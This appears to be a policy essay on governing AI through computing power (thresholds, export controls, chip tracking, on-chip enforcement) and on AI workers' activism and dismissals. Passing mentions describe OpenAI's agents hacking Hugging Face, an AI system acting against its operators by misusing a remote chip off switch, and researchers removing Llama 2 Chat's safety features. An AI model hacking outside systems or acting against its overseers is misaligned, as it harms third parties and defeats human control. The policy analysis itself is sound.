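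Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim that a Chinese network linking 40 cities reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. This is weak evidence, because Introl is a vendor and the figure describes the network rather than a frontier model trained on it. The developer would still have to obtain 35,000 chips, and suppliers might keep records of where they went.

### Excludability

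Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Data and algorithms are harder to withhold because anyone with a copy can make another. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

Trained models are also easy to copy. Training one may take tens of thousands of chips, but running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen, and the model is a file that its developer can publish or a thief can steal. People who have the file can change it. Researchers used $200 and one chip to remove the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which anyone could download.

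Distillation gives a developer some of the benefit without the file. The developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, so it benefits from compute that another company paid for. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of distilling American models. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, partly through intermediaries that hid their identity, and that distillation had made developing a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

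Some details in the advisory can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Neither American model was out by mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a common practice that American companies also use, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in the Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

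If the agencies are broadly right, counting a country's chips underestimates what its developers can build. But distillation helps followers more than leaders, because developers can only distil a model that already exists. Followers also need their own compute to train on that model's answers.

According to Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), by November 2026 Washington and the American AI companies were trying to block distillation, chip smuggling and the rental of Nvidia chips outside China at the same time. Rented chips should be the easiest of these to cut off, since the owner still controls them. Excludability works against a government trying to recover smuggled chips, because whoever holds them can deny it access.

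### Quantifiability

Chips have known speeds, so a regulator can estimate how much a data centre is able to compute, and a developer can calculate the total for a training run. Several laws use the training total to decide which models need extra scrutiny:

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Status in December 2026 | Training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties have applied since August 2025 | 12 times the threshold |
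| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | 1.2 times the threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 1.2 times the threshold |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | 1.2 times the threshold |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk". California's SB 53 also considers the developer's size, and *Landmark laws for AI transparency* puts the revenue threshold at $500 million a year. New York adopted California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An earlier version of New York's bill covered only models whose compute cost more than $100 million.

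The example model is only just above California's threshold. If it were trained on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, it would need 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations and fall below the threshold, though it might be almost as capable.

Outsiders disagree on whether any model has passed 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues knew of none in February 2024, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the threshold several orders of magnitude above current models. The Brookings claim is hard to believe, because GPT-4 had already used around 10²⁵ operations by 2023 and Colossus 2 could complete the example run in about three days. Developers could settle the matter by disclosing their totals, but they increasingly keep them secret.

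A total is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations each year for the same performance. If the requirement halved every year, the example model would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations next year, below California's threshold, and 7.5 × 10²⁴ after four years, below the EU's.

Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need enormous amounts of compute, as long as adding more keeps making models better. This is a good answer for a government that wants to monitor the leading developers, but it is less reassuring about a fixed danger, such as a model that can help design a pathogen, because that model is no safer when a better one exists elsewhere.

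Some specialised models need very little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, surpassed humans at the task with fewer than 10²³ operations. Executive Order 14110 tried to address this with a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

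The most outdated part of the 2024 paper is its account of what happens after initial training. It says later improvements typically need much less compute, but developers have since invested heavily in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. SB 53 counts this compute towards the total, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. A model that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in initial training and another 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would therefore be covered.

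The training total still leaves out the compute people use to run the model. Running a small model many times and choosing the best answer can match a larger model's performance, so two models with the same training total may differ greatly in what they can do.

### A concentrated supply chain

The other three properties are more useful to a government that has few companies to deal with. Besides ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, Sastry and colleagues point to Nvidia's share of more than 90% of data-centre graphics chip design. New competitors can't appear quickly, since the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

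Huawei is the main challenge to this, because it makes AI chips that American companies don't control. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so the total computing power Huawei produces is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. Export controls prevent its manufacturing partner from buying the machines that make the densest chips.

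Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as its entire domestic supply, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

However, a country can be far behind Nvidia and still have enough compute to train a dangerous model. If Huawei's chips sustained the same share of their peak speed as the H100s in the example, Horinger could complete that training run in about 43 days. Even at the bottom of Cottier and Bye's range, it would need about 97 days.

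In practice it would probably take longer. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, but says that developers can train models on the chips at extra cost. The Chinese company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham examines this claim, among others, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

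American control over the supply chain is therefore better suited to limiting how many frontier models China can train and run than to stopping it from training any. The Chinese government may have a similar hold over its own developers, because it can pressure Huawei.

### Is compute like uranium?

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium, another physical input to a powerful technology. Uranium is mined, processed and enriched before it can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Similarly, manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models. They liken a chip to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

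Governments have managed nuclear risks for decades, partly by tracking nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects facilities, and rules govern how uranium is tracked, exported and disposed of. The authors suggest that a similar system might follow advanced chips from the factory to the data centre. Chips might be easier to follow in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each type of equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

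Nuclear inspectors pay particular attention to "breakout time", the minimum time a state needs to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The equivalent for the example model is its training time, which would be 100 days with 35,000 H100s but only three days at Colossus 2. An inspector who visited Colossus 2 once a month could miss several complete training runs.

The comparison with uranium fails in other ways too. Uranium is radioactive, which helps inspectors detect it at borders and identify what a plant has been doing, while a smuggled chip gives off no such signal. Enriched uranium also has relatively few uses, so inspectors can infer a lot about its owner's intentions from the level of enrichment. A highly capable model might be intended for writing software, designing drugs or planning an attack.

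The most important difference from nuclear weapons is that people can copy a trained model. Building a bomb takes uranium as well as knowledge, but anyone who downloads a trained model can use it without training it, so controls on the chips used for training don't stop them. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend strong cybersecurity and want controls in place before dangerous models become widely available. Most nuclear controls came after international crises, and they didn't prevent North Korea from building a bomb.

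## What could governments do with control over computing power?

Sastry and colleagues describe three ways governments could use compute to govern AI. They could find out who is building advanced systems (visibility), influence who gets chips and for what purpose (allocation), and stop people from breaking the rules (enforcement). The paper illustrates each with four mechanisms.

The authors do not recommend any of the twelve mechanisms. They disagree widely about which, if any, would be a good idea, and they warn that the same policy could help or harm depending on the details of its design. Most of the visibility mechanisms are closer to use than the enforcement mechanisms, several of which would need redesigned chips.

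### Visibility

The cheapest way to learn who could train a frontier model is to use public information, as Epoch AI did with satellite images of Huawei's data centre. Researchers can find out who owns chips this way, but not who is using them, because most developers rent chips from cloud companies.

Cloud companies could check the identity of anyone renting a very large amount of compute, much as banks check new customers, and report to a regulator. Developers could report their own training runs. The United States moved towards this in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which told developers to notify the government before a frontier training run and to share the results of safety tests. Owners of very large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed. President Trump revoked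 the order fifteen months later. The European and state laws that use compute thresholds regulate developers, not the companies that rent them chips.

The main danger of reporting is that secrets could leak. Anyone who learned how many operations a rival's model took could estimate the cost of matching it, so a regulator's files would attract spies from companies and governments. Employees who left the regulator for a developer would also take their knowledge with them. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that such leaks could speed up the race that reporting was meant to make safer.

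An international chip registry would record each advanced chip when it left the factory and every time it changed hands. An auditor could notice, for example, that a reseller had bought 10,000 chips but could account for only 7,000. Few factories can make advanced chips, so unregistered ones would be rare. But nobody has settled how to mark each chip permanently at a reasonable cost, and an oppressive government could misuse the records. The paper suggests limiting a registry to specialised chips or large quantities.

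Workload monitoring would show what chips are doing without revealing the customer's data. Cloud companies can do some of this with existing technology. They bill by the chip-hour, so they can rule out a large training run if a customer has used too little compute. Network traffic also helps distinguish training from other work, because a cluster that answers customers' questions has constant internet traffic, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored nearby. In a more ambitious version, the chips would sign a log of their work, and an inspector could confirm that a run had stayed below a limit without seeing the model. These logs are still a research topic, and the TEE.fail attack suggests that someone with physical access to the machines might forge them.

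Badly designed monitoring could expose the private data of everyone who uses a data centre. But secrecy has dangers too. During the Cold War, mistaken American estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure to build more American ones. A government that can see a rival's data centre but doesn't know what it is for might make a similar mistake.

### Allocation

Governments can give compute to projects they think are useful. Sastry and colleagues favour "differential technological development", which means developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. For example, a government could subsidise compute for AI that finds and repairs software flaws, then give the resulting tools to hospitals and small businesses.

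Public compute is well past the pilot stage. Britain's AI Research Resource includes two supercomputers, Isambard-AI and Dawn, the second of which is at Cambridge. The EU shares supercomputers among its members through a body called EuroHPC and offers start-ups time on them through centres called AI factories. But these machines are small by commercial standards. If Isambard-AI's chips ran at the speed assumed for the last section's example training run, they would take about 21 months to complete it, compared with three days at Colossus 2.

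These schemes also do more to widen access than to steer AI towards safety. A university can use its computing hours on a risky project as easily as on a protective one, so the paper says subsidised users need oversight too. It notes that many economists prefer giving people cash to giving them goods. A malaria laboratory, for example, might rather hire a biologist than receive more chip-hours.

A more ambitious proposal is a joint international project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the physics laboratory near Geneva. Countries would pool money for a cluster that few could afford alone and use it to train frontier models, work on public goods such as clean energy, or study how to control AI. Rivals could take turns raising their contributions, each waiting for the others to match its increase. The more a country put in, the less likely it would be to have a secret project of the same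 size.

If it had no serious competitors, such a project could stop for a safety problem without falling behind. The lack of competitors would also make it dangerous, because an oppressive government that gained control of it might control the most powerful AI in the world. Sastry and colleagues call it potentially one of the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history, and they say there is no consensus on how to govern it.

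Governments could also change the pace of AI progress. The crudest way to slow it would be a quota on chip production, which would raise prices and hurt the buyers who can least afford compute. Under a second proposal, a "compute reserve" would buy most or all of the advanced chips at market prices and release them gradually. If a developer ordered 35,000 chips and the reserve let it have only half of them for the first six months, a training run planned for 100 days would take 200. Manufacturers would still have a reason to build factories, but the reserve would need a huge budget, and its chips would lose value while it held them. Its managers would also have great power over an entire industry, and Sastry and colleagues leave open whether anyone should have that power.

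### Who gets American chips

The largest experiment in allocating computing power is the American attempt to keep advanced chips out of China, which has changed direction several times. The Biden administration began requiring licences in 2022. In November 2023 it extended the requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have tied access to security conditions. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

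President Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and would pay the United States 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, began reviewing such sales case by case. Among other conditions in the Federal Register, an independent laboratory must test every shipment and buyers must screen remote users. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the H200 decision helps Chinese developers train frontier models in the short term but does not ensure that they will keep using American chips.

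Until recently, a Chinese company could also legally rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A new rule narrowed this exception on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

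The threshold for "significant" is low compared with frontier training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. They would need more than twelve years to complete the example training run. The rule therefore also covers data centres that could only run models or train much smaller ones.

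The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of concern that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, as long as the exporter reports the sale. So a Malaysian cloud company may have to wait for permission to import chips that an American competitor in the same city can buy without it.

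The harm to excluded countries is clearest when governments decide who gets computing power. Most large data centres already belong to companies from a few rich countries. Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving some existing capacity for poorer countries at a subsidised price, then helping them build their own. They acknowledge that widening access can conflict with preventing smuggling, because a government worried about smuggling will prefer to send chips to states with strong institutions, which are mostly rich.

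The November rule affected trade almost at once. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. The paper also says that banks have paused loans for some data centres with Chinese tenants.

### Can anyone tell where the chips are?

Export controls depend on knowing where chips end up. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Part of their evidence is that China reports far more servers arriving from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. Smuggling doesn't explain all of this gap, since China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it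 shipped them, and many of the servers are ordinary ones. The high average price of servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia is better evidence that they include AI chips.

BIS has had few staff to deal with this, though Congress recently raised its budget by 23%, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. American officials have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, as Reuters reported in 2025.

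A chip could instead help verify its own location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends measuring delays. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing could not answer a server in Singapore in under about 30 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because the network might be busy. IAPS considers such checks feasible in the near future and fairly cheap, since they need only new software.

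The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require some way of checking where exported chips are, such as inspections, statements from companies or location signals like these. The American chip industry's association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. In November 2026 Congress was still considering whether to include the bill in its annual defence legislation.

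Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March allows for "periodic" inspections, but a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Location checks also can't identify who is using a chip over the internet, so they would complement the remote-access rule rather than replace it.

### Enforcement

Governments could enforce rules most easily through cloud companies, which can already cut off customers. A developer planning to offer a powerful model to millions of people might have to submit an audit before renting the chips, and could lose access if it later broke the rules. Because cloud companies earn money from their customers, Sastry and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the conditions and leave the companies to apply them.

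The other three mechanisms build rules into the chips. The paper calls this approach highly speculative and says nobody has shown it would withstand attack.

Limits on networking would stop people from connecting chips into large clusters. For example, chips might communicate at full speed within an approved group of 256 and very slowly with any others. The example training run would then need 137 groups, which would spend much of their time waiting for each other's results. The limit wouldn't affect a gamer with one chip, but it might affect a scientist simulating the climate on thousands of chips. It would also do little to restrict the running of a finished model, because each copy needs only a few dozen chips.

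Under remote enforcement, a chip would carry a digital licence that the regulator renewed periodically. If the licence expired, the chip would slow down or stop. Governments could then restrict what people do with chips instead of banning sales to a whole country. For example, a Chinese hospital might be able to buy chips but not use them to train a frontier model. But hackers, or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, might use the remote off switch to shut down computers that other people depend on. Foreign buyers also may not want chips that Washington can disable. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises a similar worry about trust in connection with the much milder Chip Security Act.

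The third mechanism would require several parties to approve a large training run. The developer, a regulator and an independent auditor might each hold a digital key, and the chips would start only after all three had signed. Locks on nuclear weapons work on a similar principle. This would stop a developer from taking a huge risk alone, but it would also give the regulator and the auditor each a veto over new technology. Accepting any two of the three signatures would remove the vetoes, but the developer and a friendly auditor could then overrule the regulator. The key holders would also need to know enough about the training run to judge it, which would again put trade secrets at risk.

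### Would the guardrails work?

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails against these dangers:

1. Governments should leave out small-scale AI computing and all computing unrelated to AI. This protects ordinary people's privacy well. The specialised chips made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, and at the cloud prices the paper uses, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost around $520 million. But dangerous models may become cheap enough to train on exempt chips.
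2. They should use privacy-preserving methods. Collecting less information and limiting who sees it would help now. The stronger methods, such as signed logs, are not ready.
3. They should restrict compute in advance only when punishment afterwards would be inadequate, as with a catastrophe that nobody could pay for. The H200 decision is hard to reconcile with this. If the chips are that dangerous, a 25% payment doesn't make them safer.
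4. They should review the controls at least once a year. The United States has changed its chip rules more often than that, but the reviews the authors have in mind would ask whether the controls were achieving their purpose. The repeated reversals suggest that successive governments have not agreed on the purpose.
5. They should add legal safeguards, such as public consultation, protection for whistleblowers and review by courts. The November 2026 rule took effect on the day of its publication, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. Consultation after the fact can correct a rule, but some companies will already have lost customers.

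The guardrails deal with privacy and trade secrets better than with concentrated power. Independent courts and inspectors can restrain a regulator, but a government that has already weakened them could still use a chip registry or an off switch. None of the five guardrails does much for countries that are shut out. A Brazilian company can comment on a BIS rule, but Brazilians don't elect the government that makes it.

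### Is compute the wrong target?

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in 2023 that arms control worked for nuclear weapons because they were physical and countable, whereas AI develops in people's minds and in laboratories that outsiders can't easily observe. Sastry and colleagues quote them and reply that compute is the physical part of AI. Their argument holds for training frontier models, but not for finished models, which people can copy.

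Other critics think controls on compute could work too well. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, and Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, have warned that such controls could threaten privacy and centralize control. Thierer also worries about the economic cost. Much of the growth in digital technology came from people who could try things without asking permission, and a threshold that affects a handful of companies today may cover much of the industry in ten years. The paper accepts these risks and relies on the guardrails to contain them, which means raising the thresholds as ordinary companies start to use more compute.

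Higher thresholds would exempt some models that are still dangerous. The authors expect the largest developers to reach a dangerous ability first, which would give society some time to use the same large computers to prepare defences. That could work for a software flaw, since a company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight. It would work less well for a new pathogen, because even if a model designs a vaccine quickly, people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

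## Can AI workers change what their employers and governments do?

AI developers depend on skilled workers, who can refuse to do a job. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) asked how much power this gives those workers and whether it would last. He was at CSER at the time and drew partly on anonymous interviews with activists and diplomats. His "AI community" includes researchers, engineers, students and campaigners, and his "activism" covers anything from a private talk with an official to a strike.

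### Letters, a boycott and a walkout

The longest campaign in the paper is against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and kill targets by themselves. A coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in early 2013, and later that year the members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to discuss the subject. In July 2015 campaigners published an open letter that 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. Progress has been slow. Governments agreed only in November 2026 to start developing rules, which may not be binding.

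In April 2018, 50 researchers said they would stop collaborating with any part of KAIST, a technical university in South Korea, because they feared that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon said that it would not work on such weapons. It may never have planned to, in which case the boycott led to a public promise but did not change KAIST's plans.

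The best-known cases come from Google. In March 2018 its staff learned that the company was helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. In October it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. The walkout helped end a rule that had kept full-time employees' complaints out of court.

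Other protests achieved less. Staff at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote letters opposing their companies' work for US immigration agencies, without clear success. At Google, two employees who opposed a censored search engine for China complained that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

Belfield chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how often activism works. If a manager ignores a petition and nobody leaks it, outsiders never count the failure. They also miss some successes, because managers who expect a revolt may drop a military project before proposing it. Even the visible successes can have several causes. Google said it left the JEDI bidding partly because it lacked some of the required government certifications. Maven is stronger evidence, since Google already had the contract and gave it up two months after the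 letter.

### When experts persuade

Belfield offered two explanations for the successes. In the first, AI researchers are an "epistemic community", meaning a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their subject works, what counts as good evidence and which policies they want. He took five conditions for such a group to be persuasive from the political scientist Mai'a Cross, and thought that AI researchers had broadly met them:

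1. The issue is uncertain and politically prominent. AI was both, though he expected the novelty to wear off.
2. The experts have access to decision-makers and understand what they want. They did, and he expected this access to continue.
3. The issue involves technical systems and respected data, and the experts' goals are compatible with existing institutions. This was mostly true. Researchers had good figures on biased software, but none on the humanitarian effects of autonomous weapons, which nobody had yet deployed.
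4. The experts get involved early, or while officials are still treating the question as a technical one. They had done so, but the terms of debate were becoming more fixed.
5. The experts are credible, and more united and certain than their opponents. They had been fairly united, but the people who wanted to work with the military might prove more so.

That last doubt was justified. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, lists OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon alongside Google as companies that have accepted similar terms for military use of their AI. Google also promised after Maven not to develop AI for weapons, but removed that promise from its public principles in February 2025.

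### Bargaining power

The second explanation treats AI researchers as employees bargaining with management. Their power depends on how much they can harm the employer by refusing to agree, and on how well they can withstand the harm to themselves. Belfield used five factors from research on labour relations.

| Factor | Belfield's verdict in 2020 | Change by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products and services | Favours staff, because services need maintenance and consumer companies fear bad publicity | Military customers matter more |
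| Structure of bargaining | Favours employers, because few staff have unions and many have signed non-disclosure agreements | DeepMind staff in London are seeking a union |
| Technology of production | Favours staff, because skilled people are hard to replace | AI writes most of the leading developers' code |
| Economic conditions | Favours staff while demand for talent exceeds supply | Layoffs in much of the industry, but top researchers are still scarce |
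| Commitment to collective action | Fairly strong | Letters now unite staff of rival companies, but Google's Pentagon letter drew fewer signatures than in 2018 |

He had some evidence for the last factor. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall.

Belfield identified two open questions. One was whether the supply of AI talent would catch up with demand. Even the existing supply was uncertain, with estimates ranging from 22,400 to 300,000 people. The other was whether the community would stay united as it grew beyond people who had met at the same small conferences.

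In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a united workforce can be. After the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. It is unclear whether this was good for safety, because the board's job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. Staff also had money at stake, since the dismissal endangered a planned sale of their shares.

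### The Pentagon contracts of 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government cancelled the company's contracts and labelled it a supply-chain risk. Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter asking their own companies to hold to the same limits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). More than 30 employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also supported Anthropic in court.

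The letter addressed a collective action problem like the one that leads companies to cut corners on safety. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), the signatories argued that the Pentagon was dividing the companies through "fear that the other will give in", which works only if nobody knows where the others stand. The letter is good evidence of unity across companies, but it didn't stop OpenAI from making its own deal. After protests from staff, a resignation and a customer boycott, Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. We can't tell how much of that was due to the staff.

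Google's staff achieved less. More than 600 of them protested against a classified contract, and Google signed it the same day, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The contract gives Google no veto over what the government does and commits the company to adjusting its safety filters on request. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge told Nolan that the terms looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. About 1,000 people had signed the protest letter by early May, a third as many as signed against Maven, when Google was much smaller.

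Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, blamed layoffs and the company's closure of its internal mailing lists and social network. A DeepMind researcher said in the same article that many staff did not know about the contract.

For Maven, the Pentagon needed Google's help with a particular military project, whereas in 2026 it mainly wanted access to Gemini, a general-purpose model that Google's staff had already built. It is much easier for an engineer to refuse to build a targeting system than to refuse to improve a model that has an army among its many customers.

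### Do employees have a veto?

In an appendix, Belfield analysed employees as "veto players", whose agreement is needed for any change to the status quo. In 2020 the most prominent American AI companies mostly did not research autonomous weapons for the government. To change that, the government, the companies' managers and their staff would all have to agree, and Belfield suspected that the government and the managers had overlooked the staff.

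Change is harder when there are more veto players, when they want different things and when each is internally united. There were only three here, but their positions were far apart and the staff were fairly united, so he expected the obstacle to persist.

The Google contract went ahead although staff objected, which suggests that staff never had a real veto over military access to AI. The government can also turn to another company, as it did when Amazon and Microsoft took over the Maven work that Google had given up. One workforce can therefore block a military project by refusing only if the others refuse too, or if nobody else can do the work.

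### Does AI that writes code weaken the staff?

Belfield thought AI companies could not operate with a skeleton crew. That is less certain now that AI writes most of their code. Suppose a company has 100 engineers who all do similar work, and 30 go on strike. The company would lose 30% of its output, or only 10% if the other 70 could use AI agents to do two-thirds of the missing work.

Automation may reduce the power of ordinary engineers much sooner than that of a few senior researchers. If only five people at a company know how to rescue a failing training run and three of them resign, AI agents may not be able to replace them. With more work automated, each of the five is also responsible for more of the company's output than before. This is still a guess, because no leading developer has been through a long strike.

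The available evidence on AI workers' leverage is mixed. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that shrinking workforces had made protest harder. But in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a piece sympathetic to the union, staff describe themselves as scarce and say DeepMind hasn't laid anyone off in years. They want to organise before management can claim that AI can replace them too.

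More workers may also unite over fear of losing their jobs than over military ethics. In July 2026, union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections signed by 4,500 Google workers, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). That is more than four times the number who had signed against the Pentagon contract by May.

A union could help staff with both issues, but perhaps not equally. In May, Google refused to voluntarily recognise a union at DeepMind in the UK. On 12 November, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). About 1,000 staff would qualify.

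The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind holds that staff can bargain only over matters such as hours and holidays. If that is right, they could win the ballot and still have no say over military contracts.

### Shares and promises of silence

Company shares affect how much power staff have. Employees who have already sold enough shares can afford to resign, but those still waiting to receive shares lose money by leaving. Employees who hold shares also lose money if their employer turns down a profitable contract or delays a model.

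Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they wouldn't sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI abandoned the practice after journalists exposed it.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter demanding a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. They wanted companies to stop banning criticism, provide an anonymous way to raise concerns and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection didn't cover much of what worried them, because it was legal. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that they gave few details, though people bound by confidentiality agreements can't easily supply them. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios'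 *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

DeepMind's contracts also banned employees from disparaging the company for life. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, defied the ban in autumn 2026 after resigning over Google's military work, including Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel that Google shares with Amazon. Google had fired 28 employees in April 2024 after sit-ins against Nimbus, and the organisers later put the total at about 50.

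Liguori had more success with the contract than with Nimbus. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a Google executive told UK staff in November the company would not enforce the ban against former employees who criticised it. But a ban can silence people even if the company never sues. One employee quoted in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) said the ban's purpose was "to basically intimidate people" even if it was unenforceable.

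### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

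OpenAI said an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" in how the three handled sensitive information, and that the company did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It didn't say publicly which rules they had broken.

All three researchers deny wrongdoing, including leaking concerns about a new model to the press. Korbak says OpenAI told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting, that she had asked for it to be removed, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. Balesni worked on ensuring that advanced models could still be monitored. In their joint letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the researchers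 say he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

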